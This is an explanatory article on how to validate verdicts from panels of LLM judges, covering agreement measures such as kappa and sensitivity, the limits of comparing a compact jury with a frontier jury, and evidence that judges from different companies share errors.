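# Validating LLM Jury Verdicts Against Human Expert Graders

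## What is an LLM jury, and what would it mean to validate one?

An LLM jury is a panel of large language models (LLMs) that grades the output of another AI system. Each member, or LLM judge, votes on whether the output meets a stated standard, and a fixed rule turns the votes into one verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and as a reward signal in training. Validating a jury means finding out how often its verdicts are right, which requires expensive labels from subject experts. A cheaper check is to run a second jury of stronger models on the same outputs and count how often the two juries agree.

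### Why models grade other models

Some outputs, such as multiple-choice answers, need no judge because a program can compare them with a key. An essay, a treatment plan or a long piece of work by an AI agent can take many acceptable forms, so metrics that measure overlap with a reference answer work poorly. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that an exact-match metric penalised one family of models for tending to use British or Canadian spelling and date formats, because the reference answers used American dates.

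People handle such variation easily but slowly. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can replicate AI research, uses rubrics with hundreds of items each, and in preliminary experiments expert grading took tens of hours. RAND, the American research organisation, found that in several cases a model with a simple rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders using less than a thousandth of the time and money. This result doesn't show how the model would compare with expert graders.

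LLM grading began with single judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared its choices with human votes. They also found that judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, rewarded padding, and may have preferred their own writing. With only one judge, these biases directly affect the score. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of three smaller models, each from a different company, reasoning that pooled votes would dilute any one model's bias and cost less than one large judge.

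### From votes to a verdict

*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. An expert writes a rubric for the task. Each item, called a criterion, describes one thing the output must do and has a weight; the weights add up to 100. Every judge receives the task, the output and one criterion, and votes pass or fail without seeing the other votes. The criterion passes only if more than half of the judges vote pass, so a tie fails. The task score is the sum of the weights of the passed criteria, and the task passes if the score reaches a threshold.

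Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth 50, 30 and 20 points, and the threshold is 70. Five judges vote 5–0 to pass the first, 2–3 on the second and 4–1 on the third. The score is 50 + 0 + 20 = 70, and the task passes. If one judge changed sides on the second criterion, the score would rise to 100 and the task would still pass. If two judges changed sides on the third, the score would drop to 50 and the task would fail. A unanimous vote and a bare majority count equally in the score, although the record for each criterion preserves the difference.

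One criterion from the *AsymmetryZero* data shows what the judges have to decide. The task was to evaluate the third cohomology group of a Lie algebra, an object in abstract algebra, and the criterion required an argument that a particular expression is a "3-cocycle". The AI system had only restated general definitions. All five judges on a jury of large models voted fail, and one of them remarked that the submission used a different symbol from the rubric. On a jury of small models, three judges voted fail and two voted pass, one of them because the formula shown "is exactly what defines a 3-cocycle". Both juries therefore returned a fail, but the judges disagreed about how literally to read the rubric, and a mathematician might settle that question either way on a closer case.

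Other juries combine votes differently. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts an output only when every judge approves, a rule for settings where wrongly accepting an output is worse than wrongly rejecting one. A jury can also average its judges' marks when they grade on a scale. Rubrics vary too. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows the scoring rules of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in which physicians write the criteria and give each between −10 and +10 points, so a response can lose points for what it contains.

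### Jury with jury, jury with expert, verdict with truth

People use the word "validated" for three different comparisons.

A comparison of **jury with jury** usually tests whether a compact jury of small, cheap models could replace a frontier jury of large, strong ones without changing many verdicts. "Frontier" is a relative term here, since Looram and colleagues included Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, in the frontier jury for their *AsymmetryZero* study. They collected no expert labels, and they describe agreement with that jury as "a practical reference point rather than semantic ground truth".

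In a comparison of a **jury with human experts**, the experts grade the same outputs as the jury against the same criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, compares the majority vote of three models on each criterion with a human consensus. The result of such a comparison depends on what counts as the human answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

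The comparison of **verdict with truth** matters most, but it can rarely be made directly. For some tasks, the right answer can be observed or computed. The labels in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, for example, come from running the database queries that the models wrote. No such procedure exists for a criterion like "explains the main risk clearly to the patient", so evaluators need a reference standard, meaning labels that they agree to treat as correct. The FDA, the American medical regulator, defines a reference standard in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. Careful expert labels can often meet that definition for a rubric, but a frontier jury does not meet it merely because its models are larger. In what follows, accuracy means the share of verdicts that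 match the reference standard, so its value as a measure depends on the quality of that standard.

### Reliability and validity

These comparisons rest on an older distinction in measurement theory between reliability and validity. A grader is reliable if repeated or parallel gradings give the same answer, and valid if its answers track the quality it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too low is reliable but not valid.

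An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts that are often wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges and ran 16 of them repeatedly on the same items. The most consistent was a small model, Qwen 3 8B, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the same model picked the right answer only 64.5% of the time. Part of its consistency came from a strong tendency to favour an answer because of its position.

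In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style, which should not change a good judge's verdict. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, which should. Human annotators, not models, decided which edits did this. When the researchers set the seven judges to keep their verdicts steady on at least 90% of the style edits, the judges reacted to only about 32% of the overclaiming edits. Chen and colleagues compare a judge that is steady but insensitive to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. Their result covers only overclaiming in science, and other criteria may be easier to judge. But it bears directly on juries, because adding judges to a panel can make its verdicts steadier without making any judge more sensitive to changes that matter.

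### The measures, on one small table

Suppose a compact jury and a second grader each give a verdict on the same 100 criteria. The figures are invented.

| | Second grader: pass | Second grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compact jury: pass** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **Compact jury: fail** | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Three simple fractions describe the table. What they are called depends on who the second grader is.

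| Calculation | Result | Name if the second grader is another jury | Name if it is the reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12 + 74) / 100 | 86% | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
| 12 / 20 | 60% | Positive percent agreement | Sensitivity |
| 74 / 80 | 92.5% | Negative percent agreement | Specificity |

Positive percent agreement is the share of the second grader's passes that the compact jury also passed, and negative percent agreement is the share of the second grader's fails that the compact jury also failed. Sensitivity and specificity use the same arithmetic, but they measure how often the jury passes work that deserves to pass and fails work that deserves to fail. The FDA tells test makers not to use those two terms unless the comparison is with a reference standard. The same rule would help with LLM juries, because a compact jury that has 60% positive agreement with a frontier jury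 may have a sensitivity well above or below 60%.

The 86% looks comfortable until one notices that most of the work was bad. A "jury" that failed everything without reading it would agree with the second grader on 80 criteria out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much of the possible improvement over chance two graders achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

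The compact jury passes 18% of criteria and the second grader 20%. Two graders who passed criteria at random at those rates would both pass 0.18 × 0.20 = 3.6% of criteria and both fail 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6%, so chance agreement is 69.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.55. For the jury that fails everything, kappa is exactly zero. Verbal labels for kappa are conventions that differ between papers. A kappa of 0.55 is "moderate" on the scale used in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), but Verga and colleagues reserve that word for values above 0.6.

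Chance agreement may not fully explain a published gap between agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues report an agreement rate of 85% and a kappa near 0.48 on MT-Bench, the set of chat questions from the 2023 study, and they attribute the difference to chance. With three possible labels and chance agreement of one third, however, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement rate excludes every item that humans called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

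Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Balanced Accuracy* that kappa still measures agreement between two graders. Where a reference standard exists, they prefer measures that combine sensitivity and specificity. If the second grader in the table is the reference standard, the jury passes 60% of good work and 7.5% of bad work. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 76%. Youden's J is their sum minus one, here 0.525. If the jury makes errors at the same rates on two AI systems' work, J is also the fraction of the true difference in their pass rates that the jury would report. For systems with true pass rates of 20% and 40%, the jury would report 18% and 28.5%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 10.5 (20 × 0.525).

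The FDA's worked examples show how much a single overall agreement figure can leave out. Two medical tests each agree with an older test on 96.5% of patients, yet their positive percent agreement is 67.8% and 97.6%, because the first misses cases and the second raises false alarms. In another example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but a reference standard shows that both were wrong on seven of those 211. The new test's positive percent agreement is 90.9%, while its true sensitivity is 86.3%.

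Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. When the FDA quadruples the number of healthy patients in that example, without changing how either test performs on healthy or sick people, overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5% while positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. We therefore can't assume that a jury's agreement rate on mostly poor answers will hold for mostly good ones.

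### Why a correct ranking can come with wrong scores

Rank correlation applies when graders give scores instead of pass/fail verdicts. It compares the order in which two graders place the items and ignores the scores themselves. The most familiar version, Spearman's, takes the difference between the two ranks of each item, squares the differences and adds them up. With *n* items and no ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

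A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Consider five essays:

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Jury's score | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The order is the same, so every rank difference is zero and the rank correlation is 1. But each of the jury's scores is 30 points below the expert's. With a pass mark of 65, the expert passes three essays and the jury passes none. Such a jury would work well for choosing the best of several systems but poorly for deciding whether any is good enough to release.

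The measures also give different results on real data, though less neatly. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the best models agreed with human ratings 79% of the time, while kappa between humans and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44 and Spearman's correlation from 0.50 to 0.62. Consistent harshness also occurs in practice. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models because experts could not score every output, and found that the jury generally agreed well with expert panels but was consistently stricter. The researchers could detect and adjust for this because they had 300 expert panel scores to compare with the jury's.

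## What does agreement with a frontier jury show by itself?

Agreement with a frontier jury shows how often a compact jury could replace it without changing the verdict. How often that verdict is right also depends on the frontier jury's error rate, which comparing the two juries doesn't reveal. The *AsymmetryZero* study makes this kind of comparison and reports enough detail to work out what can be concluded from the agreement.

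### Two juries, 429 verdicts each

Looram and colleagues, from PortexAI and Stanford University, gave four AI systems 75 tasks, most of them in science and mathematics. Each system had at most ten turns per task, and 245 of the 300 attempts produced something to grade. A frontier jury and a compact jury, each with five models, then judged the same work against the same criteria under the same majority rule, which gave 429 pairs of verdicts.

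The frontier jury consisted of DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The compact jury's models had four to eight billion parameters each. All ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The frontier jury therefore excluded the leading proprietary models of early 2026, including the four whose work it graded.

| System that did the tasks | Same verdict from both juries | 3–2 splits, frontier / compact | Average task score, frontier / compact |
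|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.6% | 7.2% / 29.6% | 14.7 / 15.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 87.0% | 6.1% / 28.7% | 12.8 / 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 10.8% / 32.4% | 34.1 / 31.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.9% | 11.5% / 32.2% | 49.6 / 37.3 |

The four agreement rates average 83.7%. Across all 429 verdicts, the percentages imply 362 matches (84.4%) and 67 disagreements. The four systems had not all completed the same tasks, but their agreement rates varied about as much, from 77.8% to 92.1%, on the 63 criteria that all four had in common.

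The juries differed more in how united they were. On average, the frontier jury split 3–2 on 8.9% of criteria and the compact jury on 30.7%. The frontier jury was unanimous about 73% of the time and the compact jury about 37%. A 3–2 verdict reverses if one judge in the majority changes its vote, so a single judge could have reversed nearly a third of the compact jury's verdicts. Longer answers tended to divide both juries more, but after adjusting for length and for the system that wrote the answer, the odds of a more divided vote were still about 7.6 times as high in the compact jury. Looram and colleagues concluded that the compact jury could not replace the frontier jury where individual criteria matter.

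LLM judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and pooling their votes did not improve agreement with the clinicians in a small sample of 50 items. Without human labels, Looram and colleagues couldn't tell which jury was right on the 67 disputed criteria, or whether both were right on the 362 where they agreed.

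### What the agreement rate implies about accuracy

Suppose every criterion has a correct verdict. Let *e* be the share of criteria on which the frontier jury is wrong, and *d* the share on which the two juries disagree. Each verdict is either pass or fail, so the juries are both right or both wrong when they agree, and exactly one is right when they disagree.

Now let *x* be the share of all criteria on which the juries disagree and the frontier jury is the one in error. The compact jury makes two kinds of mistake. It shares some of the frontier jury's errors, which make up *e* − *x* of the criteria, and it departs from the frontier jury where the frontier jury was right, which happens on *d* − *x*. Adding these gives:

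compact jury's error rate = (*e* − *x*) + (*d* − *x*) = *d* + *e* − 2*x*

Since *x* can't be less than zero or more than the smaller of *d* and *e*, the compact jury's error rate must lie between |*d* − *e*| and *d* + *e*, as long as *d* + *e* is no more than 1. In the *AsymmetryZero* study, *d* is 16.3%:

| If the frontier jury is wrong on | The compact jury is wrong on |
|---|---|
| 0% | exactly 16.3% |
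| 5% | 11.3% to 21.3% |
| 10% | 6.3% to 26.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% to 36.3% |
| 30% | 13.7% to 46.3% |

Reading 83.7% agreement as 83.7% accuracy assumes that the frontier jury never errs, as in the top row. If the frontier jury errs 10% of the time, the compact jury could be clearly more accurate than the frontier jury, or it could err more than twice as often.

Nobody knows which row applies to these tasks. The closest evidence comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested all five members of the frontier jury on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Kimi K2.5 chose wrongly 13.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 33.6% of the time, with the other three in between. Llama did only slightly better than Qwen 3 8B, a member of the compact jury, which chose wrongly 35.5% of the time. These rates come from a different task, and the researchers had switched off reasoning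 in three of the five models. A majority vote might also do better than the individual models, though the gain would be smaller if they make the same mistakes. Still, the results give no reason to assume that *e* is close to zero.

The formula also implies that a compact jury beats the frontier jury it is benchmarked against whenever the frontier jury is wrong on more than half of their disagreements. The same reasoning applies to an FDA example in which two tests agreed on 211 of 220 patients. The older test was wrong on 15 patients and the tests disagreed on nine, so the new test could have been wrong on anywhere from 6 to 24. The reference standard shows that the new test was better, with eight errors, and that it was right in eight of the nine disagreements. The FDA warns that poor agreement can mean the new test is better or worse, and that no statistical method can determine which from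 the comparison alone.

If the two juries never disagreed, *d* would be zero and the compact jury's error rate would equal the frontier jury's, however high that was. Looram and colleagues propose training small models to reproduce a frontier jury's verdicts, which could push agreement towards 100% without adding any information about whether those verdicts are correct.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found a clear case of two LLM judges agreeing on a wrong verdict while testing them on examples they had written. A HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, models from different companies, both passed a response that consisted entirely of requests for more information. In its explanation, Haiku correctly concluded that the response should fail, but it recorded a pass.

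Disagreement, by contrast, sets a minimum on error even without labels. Two juries that disagree on 16.3% of criteria must have error rates that add up to at least 16.3%, so at least one of them is wrong on 8% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm from this kind of reasoning. In one demonstration, two graders marked 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for one side, a win for the other or a tie. The totals for each verdict were enough to prove, without an answer key, that the graders could not both be right at least half the time on all three verdicts. The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault, and it doesn't go off when every grader makes the same mistake.

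### How lopsided verdicts inflate agreement

A good deal of the 83.7% agreement may also be due to chance. Agreement was highest on the work of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which had the lowest scores. Both juries probably marked most criteria as failed on that work, so they would often have agreed by chance.

Looram and colleagues report neither kappa nor the share of criteria that each jury passed, so the size of this effect can only be illustrated. Suppose each jury passed 15% of criteria. If they did so independently, they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of them. Agreement of 83.7% would then give:

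kappa = (0.837 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.36

In that case, the compact jury would have passed only about 46% of the criteria that the frontier jury passed. If each jury had instead passed half of the criteria, the same 83.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.67.

A pass rate of 15% is probably too low for the study as a whole. Using each system's average task scores in place of its pass rates gives a kappa of about 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for GPT-5.4, 0.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.43 for Grok 4.20. These estimates are crude because the scores also reflect the criteria's weights and points that a program awarded. But they suggest that the 87.0% agreement on Grok's work could be weaker evidence of shared judgment than the 75.9% agreement on Gemini's.

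Chance does not always fully explain higher agreement on weak systems. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges gave 2,793 pairs of verdicts on the work of three research systems and agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. Agreement was again highest on the weakest system, at 82.9%. Kappa was also highest there, at 0.65, compared with 0.40 on the top-ranked system, so plainly bad work seems easier to judge.

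Norman and colleagues show how the gap between raw agreement and kappa varies with the benchmark. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which people preferred one answer, is the cleanest case because it avoids the problem with ties on MT-Bench. The researchers randomised the order of the two answers, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa should be roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. A judge that matches 90% of the labels should therefore have a kappa near 0.80, and the average gap across the 21 judges was about 10 percentage points. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues say they raise it. Chance agreement is a bigger problem for pass/fail verdicts on mostly poor work, where it can reach 75% or more. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which judges of AI safety overlapped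 heavily on one category of harm while their chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreements. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash passed a criterion that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 75% of the 600 disagreements. For comparisons without a reference standard, the FDA recommends publishing the full two-by-two table with positive and negative percent agreement. Such a table for the *AsymmetryZero* juries would give the pass rates that readers now have to guess.

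### Why task scores can match when criterion verdicts differ

The two juries appear to agree more closely on whole tasks than on individual criteria. The correlation between their task scores averaged 0.88 (range 0.81 to 0.93), and they gave the same score on 70% to 87% of tasks. Looram and colleagues suggest that many of the differences cancel out in the total. If each jury passes one criterion that the other fails, and the two criteria have equal weight, their task scores can still match. Some tasks also include criteria that a program checks against an exact answer. The researchers kept those points identical in both scores, which brings the scores closer together regardless of how the juries grade.

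The small number of verdicts per piece of work explains most of the rest. The study had 429 jury verdicts for 245 pieces of work, fewer than two per piece. The 67 disagreements could affect at most 67 pieces, so at least 73% of the task scores would have matched even if no disagreements had cancelled out. The stable task scores therefore largely reflect the same 84% agreement on verdicts, counted by piece of work.

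Because each task has so few criteria, a changed verdict can alter its score substantially. On Gemini's work, the two juries' scores for a task differed by 14.0 points on average, ignoring direction, and by as much as 100 points, the whole scale. The compact jury's average score was 12.3 points lower than the frontier jury's, so most of the changes were in the same direction and did not cancel out. On GPT-5.4's work, the changes nearly cancelled out, and the juries' average scores were 14.7 and 15.0.

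Both juries ranked the four systems in the same order, but Gemini's lead over Claude Opus shrank from 15.5 points with the frontier jury to 5.9 with the compact one. A noisier compact jury would produce this pattern, since random errors pull high scores down and push low ones up. So would a frontier jury that was too generous to Gemini. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that judges can pass an overall agreement check while claims about individual dimensions of quality fail. Task-level agreement may be enough for a rough ranking, but a developer who uses the criterion verdicts as a training signal or as feedback needs agreement on individual criteria.

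### What agreement is good for

Agreement directly shows whether a cheaper jury can replace a more expensive one. An organisation that switches from the frontier jury to the compact one can expect about one criterion verdict in six to change. Looram and colleagues consider that tolerable for monitoring overall results, and suggest using the frontier jury when the compact jury's members repeatedly disagree. The organisation also takes on any errors the two juries share. In rare cases, the FDA allows accuracy to be inferred from agreement, when earlier studies have measured the older test against a reference standard on similar patients. The equivalent for juries would be a frontier jury that experts had already checked on similar tasks. Then *e* would be known, at least roughly, and the bounds above would become useful.

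A second use is to notice change over time. If a system's scores from a strong judge suddenly fall, or two juries begin to disagree more often, the cause may be a change in the system or in a judge, because companies update the models behind their services, sometimes without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two possibilities by having the judge repeatedly grade a fixed set of items with human labels. Changes in the system don't affect these items, so a shift in their scores shows that the judge has changed. The human labels help show whether it has become better or worse.

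Disagreement among judges can also point to criteria that need attention. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) drops criteria on which judges are too rarely unanimous, estimating each criterion's reliability as (1 + number of unanimous items) / (2 + number of items). A criterion with seven unanimous items out of ten scores 8/12, or 0.67, and fails the strictest cut-off of 0.80. On JudgmentBench, a set of outputs with human labels, this filter raised agreement with those labels from 0.604 to 0.743 without using any human labels to choose the criteria. But the filter changes what the rubric measures, and the criteria it removes may be the ones that most need an expert. The judges gave positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and filtering did not fully remove the mismatch.

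Han and Kim kept the disputed criteria and had a model rewrite them. Their five judges, from three companies, graded news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues that already had human ratings. On the summaries, rewriting the most disputed parts of the rubric raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can handle more than two graders. Rewriting an equal number of other parts had almost no effect, so the judges had been interpreting the disputed text differently. The judges' agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (estimated change −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

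Han and Kim suggest an explanation. When a phrase has several possible readings, the model that rewrites it must choose one, and the judges' votes don't show which reading the human experts had in mind. The judges may then agree on a reading that the experts would reject. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find the unclear phrases, then settling their meaning with a small set of human labels or the experts' original instructions.

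## Why can judges from different companies make the same mistakes?

When models from different companies all agree on a verdict, their agreement is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Judges that never see each other's votes can still make mistakes on the same items, and several studies have measured how often they do.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and its condition

The mathematical case for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose every voter has the same probability of being right, this probability is above one half, and voters err independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the jury grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right less than half of the time, the majority's probability of being right falls towards zero.

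The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot isn't enough to make votes independent. It stops voters from influencing each other, but their votes can still have common causes, such as the same misleading evidence or the same way of looking at a problem. One voter's mistake then makes it more likely that the others were misled too.

The invented example below shows how much this matters. In both rows, each judge is right on 70% of items overall. In the first row, every item is equally hard. In the second, one item in five is misleading, and each judge is right 30% of the time on those items and 80% of the time on the rest.

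| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All items equally hard** | 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| **One item in five misleading** | 70% | 76% | 80% | 80% |

Larger juries do worse on the misleading items. Nine judges reach the right verdict on 10% of them, and 25 judges on 2%. Overall accuracy therefore levels off at 80%, however many judges vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for a model in which a hidden factor pushes all the voters the same way. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores behind their votes have a correlation of 0.5, the formula implies that even an infinitely large jury is wrong on about 12% of items.

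### The effective number of votes

Shared mistakes can be measured by recording a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, then calculating the correlation, *r*, between two judges' lists. The correlation is 0 if the judges share only as many errors as chance would produce, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Two judges who are each wrong on 30 of 100 items would share nine errors by chance, but about 17 if the correlation were 0.391.

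Averaging *k* independent votes divides their random variation by *k*. Correlation undoes part of this. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard result that it multiplies the variance of the vote count by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *r* is now the average over all pairs of judges. Dividing *k* by that factor gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

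effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with *r* = 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation provide 1.95, so the last four add less than a quarter of a vote in total. No number of judges with this correlation could provide more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6, effective votes.

Calculating *r* requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, so without expert labels nobody can work out the effective number of votes for the two *AsymmetryZero* juries.

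### Nine judges, about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven companies judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled every pair. Kohli sampled 1,000 pairs, with equal numbers from the third that divided people least, the middle third and the third that divided them most, and treated the most popular human label as correct.

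Individually, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same error patterns but independent votes, allowing for the fact that some items were harder than others. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as its best member, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. (On a two-way question, nine independent voters with these error rates would reach only about 87%. The prediction is higher here because there are two wrong labels, so wrong votes can divide between them.)

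All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items. They were right on 290 of these and wrong on 29, an error rate of 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the panel was wrong 36.9% of the time. An audit therefore needs to include unanimous verdicts too.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent:

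| Condition | Effective votes | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| More randomness in the models' output | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | 1.94 | 69.2% |

Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and written reasoning made the errors more alike. Mixing companies helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, below the 2.09 that the formula gives for seven judges with the original correlation.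 Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro made the panel 1.3 points more accurate.

Giving better judges more weight did not help much either. Weights based on each judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though setting the weights required the human labels. Across four datasets, none of the stable methods closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

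These results come only from classifications and choices between two answers, so judging a long piece of work against a rubric may produce a different correlation. Newer models have also overtaken all nine judges. A more serious problem is that the study treated the majority label as the truth, even though at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. On the rest, some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that fewer people chose. This can't explain all the shared errors, since the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 clearer items and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed labels. On RewardBench, the panel was right 92.7% of the time, and its best member 95.5%.

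Kohli also found that item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer measure. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Some items may be easy for people but hard for every model, and the resulting errors would count as unexplained under this method.

### Do better models make more varied mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors become more correlated as the models improve. Its data were published answers to multiple-choice questions, including those of 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options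 per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs of models had the most similar errors. On the larger leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for these factors. Part of that pattern could come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer are marked as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

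The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Weaker models scored too high because their wrong answers were marked correct when they matched the key, while models better than the marker scored too low. In the same way, a compact jury marked against a frontier jury gets credit for the mistakes they share.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer models on rubrics to see whether a different kind of judge would make different mistakes. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared one such model, Jev, with three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on about 5,000 human-labelled judgments from seven benchmarks. From each of the seven sets that mainly used graded scales, they took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about.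 The LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers would have expected 50.3%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label.

The result was similar for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, against 47.9% expected. On HealthBench's pass/fail criteria, they repeated 44.4%, against 24.8% expected. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and no jury made up of these judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. However, many of Jev's confident errors may be disputable rather than wrong. Several people had rated the item in 72 of the 84 cases, and they disagreed with each other in 62 of those.

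Adding more votes from one model helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited juries made by asking the same model repeatedly in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On LLMBar, a test in which the judge picks the better of two answers, error correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Formulas that assumed independent errors missed the true accuracy of such juries by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for a formula that included the correlation. Juries of different models also did worse than independence predicted. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries, drawn from the five strongest small judges, beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

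### Which causes are known?

These studies show that models from different companies share errors, at least on the tasks tested. They also show that related models tend to share more of them and that changing the prompt doesn't remove the problem. They provide much less evidence about the cause, because none of them varied what the models had in common and measured the effect on their judgments.

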